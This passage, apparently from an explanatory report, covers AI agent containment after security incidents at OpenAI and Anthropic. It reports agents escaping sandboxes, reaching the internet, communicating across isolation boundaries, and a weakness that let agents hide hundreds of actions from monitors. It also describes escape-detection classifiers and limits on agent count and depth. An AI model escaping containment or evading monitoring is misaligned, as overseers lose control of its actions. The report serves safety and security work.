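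| OpenAI: stop runs by type, or automatically if staff don't respond | In development in August | No results given |
| Anthropic: stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests | Done | Tests by its own models continue |
| Anthropic: block escape attempts and end the task | Running in internal tests and higher-risk training | No detection rate given |
| Anthropic: stop staff from accidentally running less protected agents | Being built | None yet |

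Removing the shared login did not stop the messages because the rebuilt repository still accepted some requests without a login. This is a good reason to test a repair by having agents try to get around it.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences on a large scale before it resumed training. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across isolation boundaries. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

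Outside evidence is more limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several weaknesses. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

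Anthropic's new classifier automatically checks for attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, the staff who receive an alert can end an experiment, but in August the company was still defining who decides when to pause work, isolate systems and restore them. Ending a task automatically is faster than waiting for staff to act, but each false alarm then stops legitimate work before anyone has looked at it.

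Anthropic also changed its rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. By default, the tests should have no internet access, and testers should check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. In the earlier incidents, Claude had been told it had no access, which Anthropic thinks may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

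Better isolation may not work for long. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". The agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives, they will look for new weaknesses in it. This supports repeating the tests with each new model and training models to have no motive to escape.

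### Would limits create fewer, more powerful agents?

A tight limit on the number of agents could make some systems more dangerous. If a company replaces five agents with one, that agent needs the permissions of all five and could leak customer records without another agent's help. The company also loses the speed and uncluttered contexts that led it to divide the work.

Depth limits have a similar drawback. To fit about 781 agents into two levels below the top agent instead of four, each agent above the bottom level would need about 27 subagents instead of five, and would have less attention for each one.

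These are good reasons to avoid very low limits on number or depth, but they don't apply to limits on permissions. Limits on total computing also let a company divide a job among many narrow agents, though they slow the work down. If Ord's estimate of λ (0.5 to 0.7) holds, halving the number of agents makes progress 29% to 38% slower. It also halves the number of actions to monitor, if each agent stays as busy as before. The slowdown is probably worth accepting for agents that can release software or read customer records, but not for agents that only summarise public documents.
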